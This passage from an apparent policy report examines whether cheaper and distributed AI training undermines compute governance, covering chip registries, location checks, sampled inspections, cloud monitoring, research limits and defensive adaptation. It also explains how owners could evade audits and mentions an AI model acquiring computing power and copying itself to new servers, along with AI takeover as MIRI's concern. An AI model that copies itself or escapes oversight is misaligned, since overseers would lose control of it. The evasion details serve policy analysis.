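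Their point about ownership holds up better, and Kryś and colleagues largely agree with it. Low-communication training lets the chips be spread across more places, but it needs at least as many of them, and more if the method is less efficient. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful. The two sides differ mainly in the kind of run they have in mind. Only a dozen owners may have enough chips to train a frontier model, but the number who can train a model of any fixed ability grows every year because it takes fewer chips.

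*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper for MIRI, finds that splitting a run can defeat limits on individual sites at some extra cost. It recommends backing such limits with chip tracking, financial investigation and whistleblower protection.

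## Tracking chips, customers and people instead of buildings

A developer who spreads a training run over many buildings still has to obtain and pay for chips and find people who can run them. Regulators can look for evidence of these activities without finding a data centre. But large purchases, cloud bills and teams are easier to notice than small ones, so cheaper training weakens these methods too, some faster than others.

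### How many chips there are to track

In late 2025 the world's AI chips totalled about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The stock has probably more than doubled since. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grew at the same rate, it is now about 39 million. Scaling up Epoch's survey of data centres to the whole world, assuming the efficiency of the Abilene site, gives about 36 million.

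A 90-day run at the EU threshold needs about 3,250 H100s, or one in every 12,000. American law doesn't yet require anyone to track these chips after they are sold. If tracking began at the end of 2027 and the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, untracked chips sold before then would make up 40 per cent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2028 and 16 per cent at the end of 2029.

The falling percentage is less reassuring than it looks because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which new sales don't reduce. A thousand untracked H100s running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, more than the EU threshold.

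Evidence on smuggling is patchy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) quotes one expert's view that most assessments find the diversion of chips "relatively small and insignificant". A single case can still involve a lot of computing power. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news outlet, reports that in March the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending American servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China. That sum would have bought 80,000 H100s at about $31,000 each. This is 0.2 per cent of the world's stock, but enough for two dozen simultaneous training runs at the EU threshold. The charges are allegations, and one case doesn't show how much smuggling there is overall.

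Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Smuggled chips may well be missing from such records.

### Registries from factory to disposal

A chip registry would give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owners from manufacture to destruction. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how governments could build one. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make chips efficient enough for large-scale training. An international body could count the chips they make, for example by filming key machines continuously.

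Chips are harder to count after the wafers leave the factory, because more companies can cut up and package wafers than can make them. Each holder would therefore have to pass the chips on securely and would be responsible for any that went missing. The final buyer's name would go into the directory, and owners would have to report resales and breakages. An owner who claimed to have lost many chips could expect an investigation.

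Such a registry needs the cooperation of chipmakers, packaging plants, distributors and buyers. It would reveal someone quietly accumulating thousands of chips, but not what they were doing with them. Until one exists, Ansari thinks governments can analyse customs data for unusual trade routes.

As training gets cheaper, a dangerous training run requires a smaller chip purchase. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year for three years, fewer than 50 of Nvidia's GB200 chips could do what takes 3,250 H100s today. Many ordinary businesses could place an order of that size. The registry would still include the order, but officials would have far more buyers to check. Resales would also matter more, because a small group could assemble what it needed from a few second-hand servers.

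Registries also depend on the small number of chip factories. China is investing heavily in its own chip industry, and Ansari warns that a handful of countries may not be able to impose tracking on everyone for long. Assessments of how far China lags behind vary widely.

### Location checks and the American bill

A chip's response time can help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to travel there and back, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. An inspector can narrow down the location by using several servers in different places.

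Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. H100s already contain secure hardware that could sign the replies. But the chipmaker has to supply the software and the owner has to install it, and Scher and colleagues think some owners wouldn't install it.

Congress has been considering such checks since May 2025 in a bill called the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, statements from companies, and location signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a member of Congress and a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's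 representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing. The technical estimates support Foster's account, though he has an interest in giving it.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would apply to chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require a security mechanism and could choose which kind. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that one option is "periodic" audits, which would not have to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date of an audit can move chips before the inspectors arrive.

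On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. They expected the House to vote as early as that week. Neither chamber had yet passed the text.

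If the final law keeps the March version's scope, it will leave out chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. It could catch a smuggler, but not an American developer who trained a dangerous model domestically, or anyone who used a chip for a forbidden run without moving it from its approved address.

### Chips that keep evidence of their work

Shavit's proposal was the first full design for checking what chips have done. It combines the registry, records kept on the chips, and random inspections.

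1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software briefly stops the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. The owner stores this snapshot. The chip keeps a hash of it, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights from different stages.
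3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the registry. They check the serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript that would lead to exactly those weights. Inspectors repeat a few short stretches of the training to see whether the results match.
5. If the transcript is genuine, it reveals how large the run was, what data it used and whether it broke the rules.

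The snapshots have to come at random times, or the owner could load false weights just before each one. To protect trade secrets, the owner at first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The checks on the real data run on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections.

The design doesn't require tamper-proof chips. Someone with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's security, but this usually damages the chip in ways an inspector can see. Ansari argues that even a government could hardly alter thousands of chips one by one, and considers sabotage during design or manufacturing a greater threat because it could affect a whole production run.

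### The sampling logic

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Suppose an owner has 1,000 chips and uses 100 of them for such a run. A randomly chosen chip then has a 10 per cent chance of having taken part. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that worked on the run for 30 days has a 95 per cent chance of having saved at least one. Each inspection therefore has about a 9.5 per cent chance of finding evidence:

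chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 0.095)^(chips inspected)

Ten inspections would catch the run 63 per cent of the time, and 24 would catch it 90 per cent of the time. If the owner had used only 10 chips, a tenth as many, inspectors would need about 240 inspections for the same 90 per cent chance.

Training for longer on fewer chips doesn't help the owner avoid detection much, because inspectors have more chances to sample the chips. Shavit calculated how many H100s inspectors would have to check each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a year-long run within 30 days of its end.

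| Size of run | Owner with 1,000 chips | Owner with 100,000 chips | 10 million chips worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |

These numbers are cautious in one respect, because they are based on the owner's chips always working at peak speed. At a more realistic speed, the run would need more chips, and inspectors would find one of them sooner. However, the guarantee covers only runs at least twice the size in the first column.

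The last column matters if several owners, or a whole country, each contribute a few chips to a shared run. Inspectors then have to treat the world's stock as if it had one owner. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could police runs of about 10^25 FLOP worldwide. He assumed a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is 30 million H100-equivalents, fairly close to today's stock. At 39 million, it would take about 300 inspectors. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

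The number of inspections needed would keep growing, because it rises with the world's computing capacity and with every reduction in the size of the run that inspectors want to catch. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year while the computation needed for a fixed ability falls 1.6-fold, inspections grow fourfold a year and would require 19,000 inspectors after three years. If the computation needed falls threefold a year instead, they would require more than 120,000. But frontier runs have been growing faster than the world's stock of chips, so they should remain detectable with few inspections.

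### The floor that unmonitored chips set

Shavit admits that the system can't reliably detect training runs below a certain size, because developers could use chips that inspectors don't monitor. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to upgrade or even find them. Developers can also train on consumer chips, though somewhat less efficiently.

When Shavit wrote, hundreds of thousands of AI chips had already left the factories. The proposal relied on newer chips gradually making them unimportant. That may be right for frontier training, where a few thousand old H100s matter little. But if an ability takes less computation to train each year, the same chips become more useful for training it. A thousand H100s could reach the EU threshold in a year today. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years those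 chips could train an equally capable model in about two weeks.

Consumer chips used to be a poor substitute for data-centre chips because they exchange data slowly. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, can transfer 64 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, compared with 900 for the H100. Low-communication training makes this less of an obstacle, though the runs on volunteers' graphics cards have so far been small. Shavit anticipated the problem and suggested that governments might then have to monitor data centres directly, or regulate the fast network switches that link many such cards.

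Some data-centre chips would escape monitoring as well. The same hardware can run climate models or train language models, and Shavit found no simple way for a chip to detect which task it is running. Until researchers solve this, owners would need permission to exempt some of their chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

Verifying the transcripts is also an unsolved problem. An owner willing to spend more on faking a transcript than the original training cost might succeed. Researchers have already defeated early versions of the checks, and Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future work.

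### What exists and what needs development

Ansari sorts 20 hardware-related measures by how close they are to being used. Ansari bases the ratings on published research and chooses the more cautious rating where sources disagree.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, analysis of trade data, physical inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks in software, identity checks on cloud customers |
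| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip, proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic approval |

Most of the mature measures show who has chips and roughly how heavily the chips are used. An international treaty would depend mainly on measures in the third row, because countries that distrust each other can't rely on each other's reports.

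H100s already have counters that record operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner who wanted to cheat could probably interfere with them. One alternative is a separate security processor, in a sealed case, that monitors all the data going into and out of the AI chip. Another is to spread 10,000 tiny security circuits over the chip, each of which stops working unless an authority renews its permission. These circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors, though Ansari suspects that proper protection against attack would make them larger.

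Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, a total of five and a half to eight years. In that time, the computation needed for a fixed ability would fall 13- to 43-fold at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and more than 400-fold at the faster one. A counter introduced then could still measure frontier runs, but many of the abilities that worry regulators today might need too few chips for the count to matter.

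Remote off-switches also raise a political problem. Whoever controls the permissions could disable another country's computers, so countries that import their chips have good reason to object. Some designs would require the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

### Cloud customers

A developer who rents chips never appears in a registry as an owner, so regulators need the cloud company's help to find out who is using them. For billing, the company already records which chips a customer rents, for how many hours and how they are connected. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

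Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one set of tests, it was 95 per cent accurate across ten types of model. Nobody tried to deceive the software in these tests, so they are weak evidence of how well it would detect training that customers were trying to hide.

Identity checks would work much as they do at banks, with the cloud company verifying who the customer is, who ultimately owns the business and what the computing is for. As with banks, a customer can split its computing among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. Cloud companies would have to share information to detect this, and competitors in different countries have little reason to do that unless the law requires it. Even then, the checks wouldn't cover developers who own their chips.

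The 2023 executive order, since revoked, required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new defence bill would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. This rule would complement location checks, because a company can rent a chip abroad and use it without moving it.

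Cloud checks also become less effective as training gets cheaper. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, and few customers buy that much. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model of the same ability would take about 260,000 H100-hours after three years. Further training of a published model, as in the $600 example, takes a few hundred hours and would not stand out among ordinary accounts.

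### Money and insiders

Financial records can reveal a large project even when its chips are scattered. At $31,000 each, 3,250 H100s cost about $100 million, and a payment of that size normally passes through banks that must verify their customers' identities. Investigators can trace it through shell companies to the real owner, as they do in money-laundering cases. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips deliver 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, the hardware needed to train an equally capable model would cost little more than $1 million after three years. Banks process payments of that size all the time, and without some other reason for suspicion, an investigator would not know which ones to examine.

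People can notice things that machines don't record. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI research. They propose interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes, alongside the work of intelligence agencies. An insider can also explain what a run is for, which a registry or location check can't show.

Small projects have fewer potential informants. If 100 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 95 per cent. With ten people, it is 26 per cent. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but colleagues influence one another, so the true figures would differ.

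Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal and prosecution makes them more likely to come forward, and so does rewarding them. If each person's chance of reporting rose from 3 to 10 per cent, the ten-person project's chance of exposure would rise to 65 per cent. Some financial regulators pay whistleblowers a share of the fine, which works best against a rich company. A small group may have no money to pay a fine, so a government that wanted tips about small projects would have to fund the rewards itself. Whistleblowing also requires someone who disapproves of the project, and a small group with a shared goal may have no such person.

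### Personal computers and Mueller's objection

All these measures collect information about what people do with computers. Ansari warns that they could expose commercial secrets, threaten personal privacy, and create registries that an oppressive government could use against its opponents. Large AI companies might also use strict rules to keep out smaller rivals and academic researchers.

Supporters of monitoring mostly answer objections by limiting what it would cover. Shavit's system would not monitor personal computers, and Shavit calls policing them "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. They respond to the charge that their treaty would help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands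 of one to ten people. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers, openness and control by several countries.

Their comparison persuades only readers who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. The promise to leave personal computers alone answers the privacy objection better, but it gives up some control. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring data centres alone will eventually not be enough if algorithms keep improving.

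Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, doubts that the whole approach can work. According to Ansari, Mueller argues that the computing behind AI is "just distributed computing", and that a government would need total control over the world's networked computers to govern it as a general capability. Mueller considers such control unrealistic at best. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature.

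Mueller's objection goes too far for frontier training. The largest runs use specialised chips from a few factories, and a government can keep count of those without controlling every laptop and server. Shavit's sampling figures show that inspectors could find such runs by checking a small fraction of the chips. The objection is much stronger for runs that need only a few dozen chips or a collection of gaming computers. To catch all of those, a government would need something close to the control Mueller describes. Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps improving, even frontier runs could become hard to detect within a decade.

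## What is left when small training runs become dangerous

If a few dozen chips, or a collection of gaming computers, are enough to train a model with a dangerous ability, no government will be able to find every such run. A government could try to prevent this by slowing the research that makes training cheaper. Failing that, it could restrict how widely people use dangerous models, or build defences before the ability spreads.

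### Slowing the gains in efficiency

MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues argue that without limits on research, steady progress in algorithms would keep shrinking the clusters that inspectors have to watch, until a dangerous training run could be done on ordinary consumer computers. They also cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of steady progress. Another such jump could come with little warning. Someone might also find a different way of building AI that needs far less computation. People learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

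The case for limits depends mainly on steady progress, because nobody can say how likely a new paradigm is. Breakthroughs may also help small runs less than the Transformer example implies, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer saved more compute in larger runs. If later breakthroughs follow that pattern, they will help large, visible developers more than hidden ones.

The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on methods for training outside monitored sites, which would probably include new work on DiLoCo. A technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research, but work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would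 stay legal.

Chip research would be easier to police than algorithm research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests working with the three main companies that sell chip-design software and the few that manufacture advanced chips. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, better chips account for only about a quarter of the fall in training costs.

For algorithms, MIRI relies on the claim that few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six leading models and, allowing for companies that don't publish such lists, estimated that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work, and pay them to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet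 nuclear scientists. Tracking this small group would do less to control abilities that AI models already have, because someone who couldn't build a frontier model might still find a way to reproduce one with less computing power. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

The research doesn't always need much equipment either. Scher cites a finding by Peter Barnett, also of MIRI, that developers produced about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s is half the treaty's cluster threshold, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every such cluster. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier need bigger and more visible tests. Someone who only wants to make small runs more effective doesn't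 need them.

AI systems that do research would further weaken the argument about scarce skills. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. An AI system has already found the changes behind one of nanochat's records. A secret project with a capable enough model would need chips but no human experts, so there would be fewer people to interview or recruit as informants. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes that the rules developers write for their models forbid helping with such research. That might work for models that companies keep on their own servers, but anyone with a model's weights can train it to ignore the rule. However, closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

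A ban on the research could still slow progress a great deal without stopping it. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Without a ban, the computation needed falls threefold each year, so a tenfold fall takes about two years. If progress slowed to a tenth of that pace, the same fall would take about 21 years. Progress might slow much less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas and AI systems could replace some of those who left.

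Enforcement would greatly restrict scientific freedom. Scher's list of 28 ways to check compliance includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, lie detectors and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Supporters point to American law on nuclear weapons, which since 1946 has treated certain information as secret from the moment anyone creates it. But American courts have never settled whether this "born secret" rule violates free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Nuclear weapons makers also depend on enriched uranium, a physical ingredient that algorithms lack. Even so, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes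 that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

Limits on research also have to come early. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make a published method secret again. Limiting research assumes that small developers are still years away from training the dangerous model when the limits begin. It does little about a model whose weights are already public.

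### Controlling large-scale use

A model that is cheap to train can still be expensive to use on a large scale. According to Barnett, today's frontier models take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run one copy. But Sastry and colleagues point out that serving thousands of users takes thousands of chips in specialised data centres. Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself spread its abilities on a large scale, because most people can't afford enough computing power to run many copies.

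Governments could intervene through the companies that supply this computing power. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) proposes requiring cloud companies to track customers who use far more computation to run a model than its developer used to train it. The paper acknowledges that this would be more intrusive than looking for large training runs, because the cloud company would have to learn something about what the customer was doing. A limit tied to training computation would also become stricter as training required less computation, and would catch more harmless services.

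Of the 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models that Ansari (2026) assesses in *Beyond Training*, 15 build on technology already in commercial use. None of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the models itself. People who retrain an open-weight model can remove its built-in safeguards, although a cloud company could still close their accounts. The paper's ratings assume that a commercial provider runs the model, so they don't cover someone who runs it on their own hardware.

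How much these controls help depends on the harm. For example, someone might use a model with 40 billion active parameters to try to influence ten million voters. Writing each voter one personal message of 500 tokens would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or 12 days on a single H100 at 40 per cent of its peak speed. Holding a 20,000-token conversation with every voter every day would take about 460 H100s. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train, so the actual time and number of chips would be several times higher. A cloud company might notice the conversations but would probably miss the messages, even though both would reach the same number of people.

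Other harms that need many chips include attacking thousands of companies at once and replacing an AI company's research staff with copies of a model. Guiding one person through making a biological weapon takes only one copy. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that capable models on local hardware have made this kind of misuse impossible to detect. Breaking into a single poorly defended company may also take just one copy, since AISI estimates that a long attempt at its simulated attack costs $46. Barnett also warns of a model that can acquire computing power and copy itself to new servers, which could start with one copy and grow to many.

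Even one copy might be expensive to use if a dangerous ability depended on very long reasoning. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the rule of thumb that ten times as much computation during use improves a model about as much as five times as much training. By that rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with nearly 10^27 if it used 10,000 times as much computation on each task. A task that normally cost $1 would then cost $10,000. Ord concludes that stolen or published weights would matter less in that case, because the user would still have to pay for the computation. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of the argument, says only that they would matter "somewhat" less. In practice, many methods of using extra computation stop helping well before a 10,000-fold increase.

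Falling prices would soon erode this protection. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that pace, Ord's $10,000 task would cost about $770 after a year and $60 after two. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. A millionth of that memory could run dozens of agents on frontier models, or thousands on efficient open models.

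Controls on large-scale use can begin after a model's weights are public, so they can work even if the ability spreads quickly. But they depend on running many copies remaining expensive and on cloud companies remaining the main source of computing power. Kryś and colleagues note that developers are working on ways to run models across networks of independent computers, which could leave no company for a regulator to contact. If a harm takes only one copy, these controls no longer protect against it once someone can run the model on their own machine.

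### Using the delay to build defences

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, propose reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. They describe three kinds of measures. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive, defence stops an attempt from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

A terrorist group might use a downloaded model to attack a power grid. International agreements on prosecuting such attackers might deter them, and better monitoring of the grid's computers could expose them early. The grid's operators could also use AI to find and repair flaws before the attack. If it still succeeded, engineers would follow a restart plan they had already practised while backup generators kept hospitals running, no matter how new the attackers' model was.

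In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for such work an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people learn what leading models can do, or soon will, and ends when bad actors can use models with the same abilities. Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe, but thinks that trying to keep a fixed ability from them forever would become more invasive and less effective every year. She compares it to a world in which bomb makers needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

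For biological weapons, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing medicines that work against many different viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these measures as a sketch. Pilz and colleagues likewise argue that even if anyone can get instructions for making a pathogen, controls on DNA orders and laboratory equipment could keep a malicious user from carrying them out. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

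The time to prepare has two parts:

time to prepare = warning before the ability appears + delay before it spreads

Suppose forecasters predict an ability a year before the first model has it, and an open-weight model matches that model five months later. Defenders then have 17 months to prepare. If its developers waited another year before publishing the open-weight model, defenders would have 29 months. Toner supports both better forecasting and limited delays in release.

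The measured delays of a few months are long enough for some defences but too short for others. Defenders had about five months between Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a power company can hardly replace all its old control systems, and new vaccines and disease-monitoring networks usually take years. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after they were widely understood. Pilz and colleagues point out that some defensive AI tools would also need legal permission to enter sensitive networks.

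Adaptation therefore depends on finishing the work in the time that the warning and the delay together provide, and before the next threat arrives. Toner says she wouldn't like the world's chances if several new kinds of attack appeared within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

### Whether defence can keep up

Scher and colleagues reply that building defences is a noble aim but won't be enough, because some attacks will remain much cheaper than the defences against them. Biological weapons are their main example. They also expect a dangerous period even in fields where defence eventually wins. For example, AI could become able to attack critical computer systems before engineers finish securing them. A superintelligent AI might also invent new weapons or methods of psychological manipulation. They consider it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one new technology will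 be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against.

The Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues described are good evidence of such a dangerous period in cybersecurity. The broader claim is harder to assess, because Scher and colleagues give plausible examples but don't estimate what attack and defence would cost. Pilz and colleagues share their concern about biology, but suggest that leading developers could compensate for a small advantage in ability by running more or faster copies of their models. That helps more with searching software for flaws than with a defence that has to be manufactured and delivered to millions of people, while an attacker needs to succeed only once.

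Defences that don't depend on knowing the exact attack avoid part of this problem. Protective equipment can work against a pathogen that nobody has seen before, and a backup generator works whatever caused the power cut. But such defences would have to be very effective. In the earlier illustration with 300 actors, defences that stopped nine out of ten disasters would reduce the yearly chance of at least one from 95 to 26 per cent, which is still far too high for a catastrophe that could kill millions.

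MIRI and Toner disagree partly because they are worried about different things. MIRI mainly wants to prevent AI systems from taking control, and believes a single failure would be irreversible. Toner's argument covers misuse of AI by terrorists and others. She excludes AI takeover because humanity has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than itself. Someone could accept her case for adapting to misuse and still support MIRI's limits as protection against superintelligence. They conflict over misuse, where Toner expects permanent restrictions to fail and MIRI expects adaptation to fail.

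### Which responses fit together

Adaptation and controls on large-scale use are the easiest to combine. Cloud companies can look for operations that need hundreds of chips, while DNA screening and backup systems deal with attacks that need only one copy of a model. Individual countries can start on both without waiting for a treaty.

Limits on research could give defenders more time, but only against developers who train from random weights. A group with $60,000 would have to wait about five years to reproduce a leader's $100 million model, or about 19 years if algorithms stopped improving and chips continued at their present pace. The extra time would not help if a company published an equivalent model after five months, so governments that wanted to use research limits to gain time would also have to restrict the publication of weights.

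MIRI's treaty is also in tension with plans to defend society with better AI. Bernardi and colleagues want defenders to use frontier models to fix weaknesses before widely available models can exploit them. Under the treaty, nobody could train a new frontier model, so defenders would be limited to existing ones, as would attackers who obeyed the limits or couldn't get round them. The treaty could give defenders more time but not stronger models, so whether they would benefit depends on which they need more.

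If AI systems can do AI research, limiting that research would also require controlling how those systems are used. Barnett suggests monitoring what models do or allowing chips to run only approved models. He thinks even small clusters would need such checks if they could run a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher compares approved-model lists to the digital locks publishers put on films and music, which have a poor record.

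Heim and Pilz propose a more selective combination, in which governments prepare for most abilities to spread but act early to delay those that heavily favour attackers. This would limit the burden on ordinary research if officials could tell which abilities to delay. Pilz and colleagues think officials would need to test attack and defence with the newest models, which requires leading developers to share those models securely with trusted researchers before others can reproduce them.
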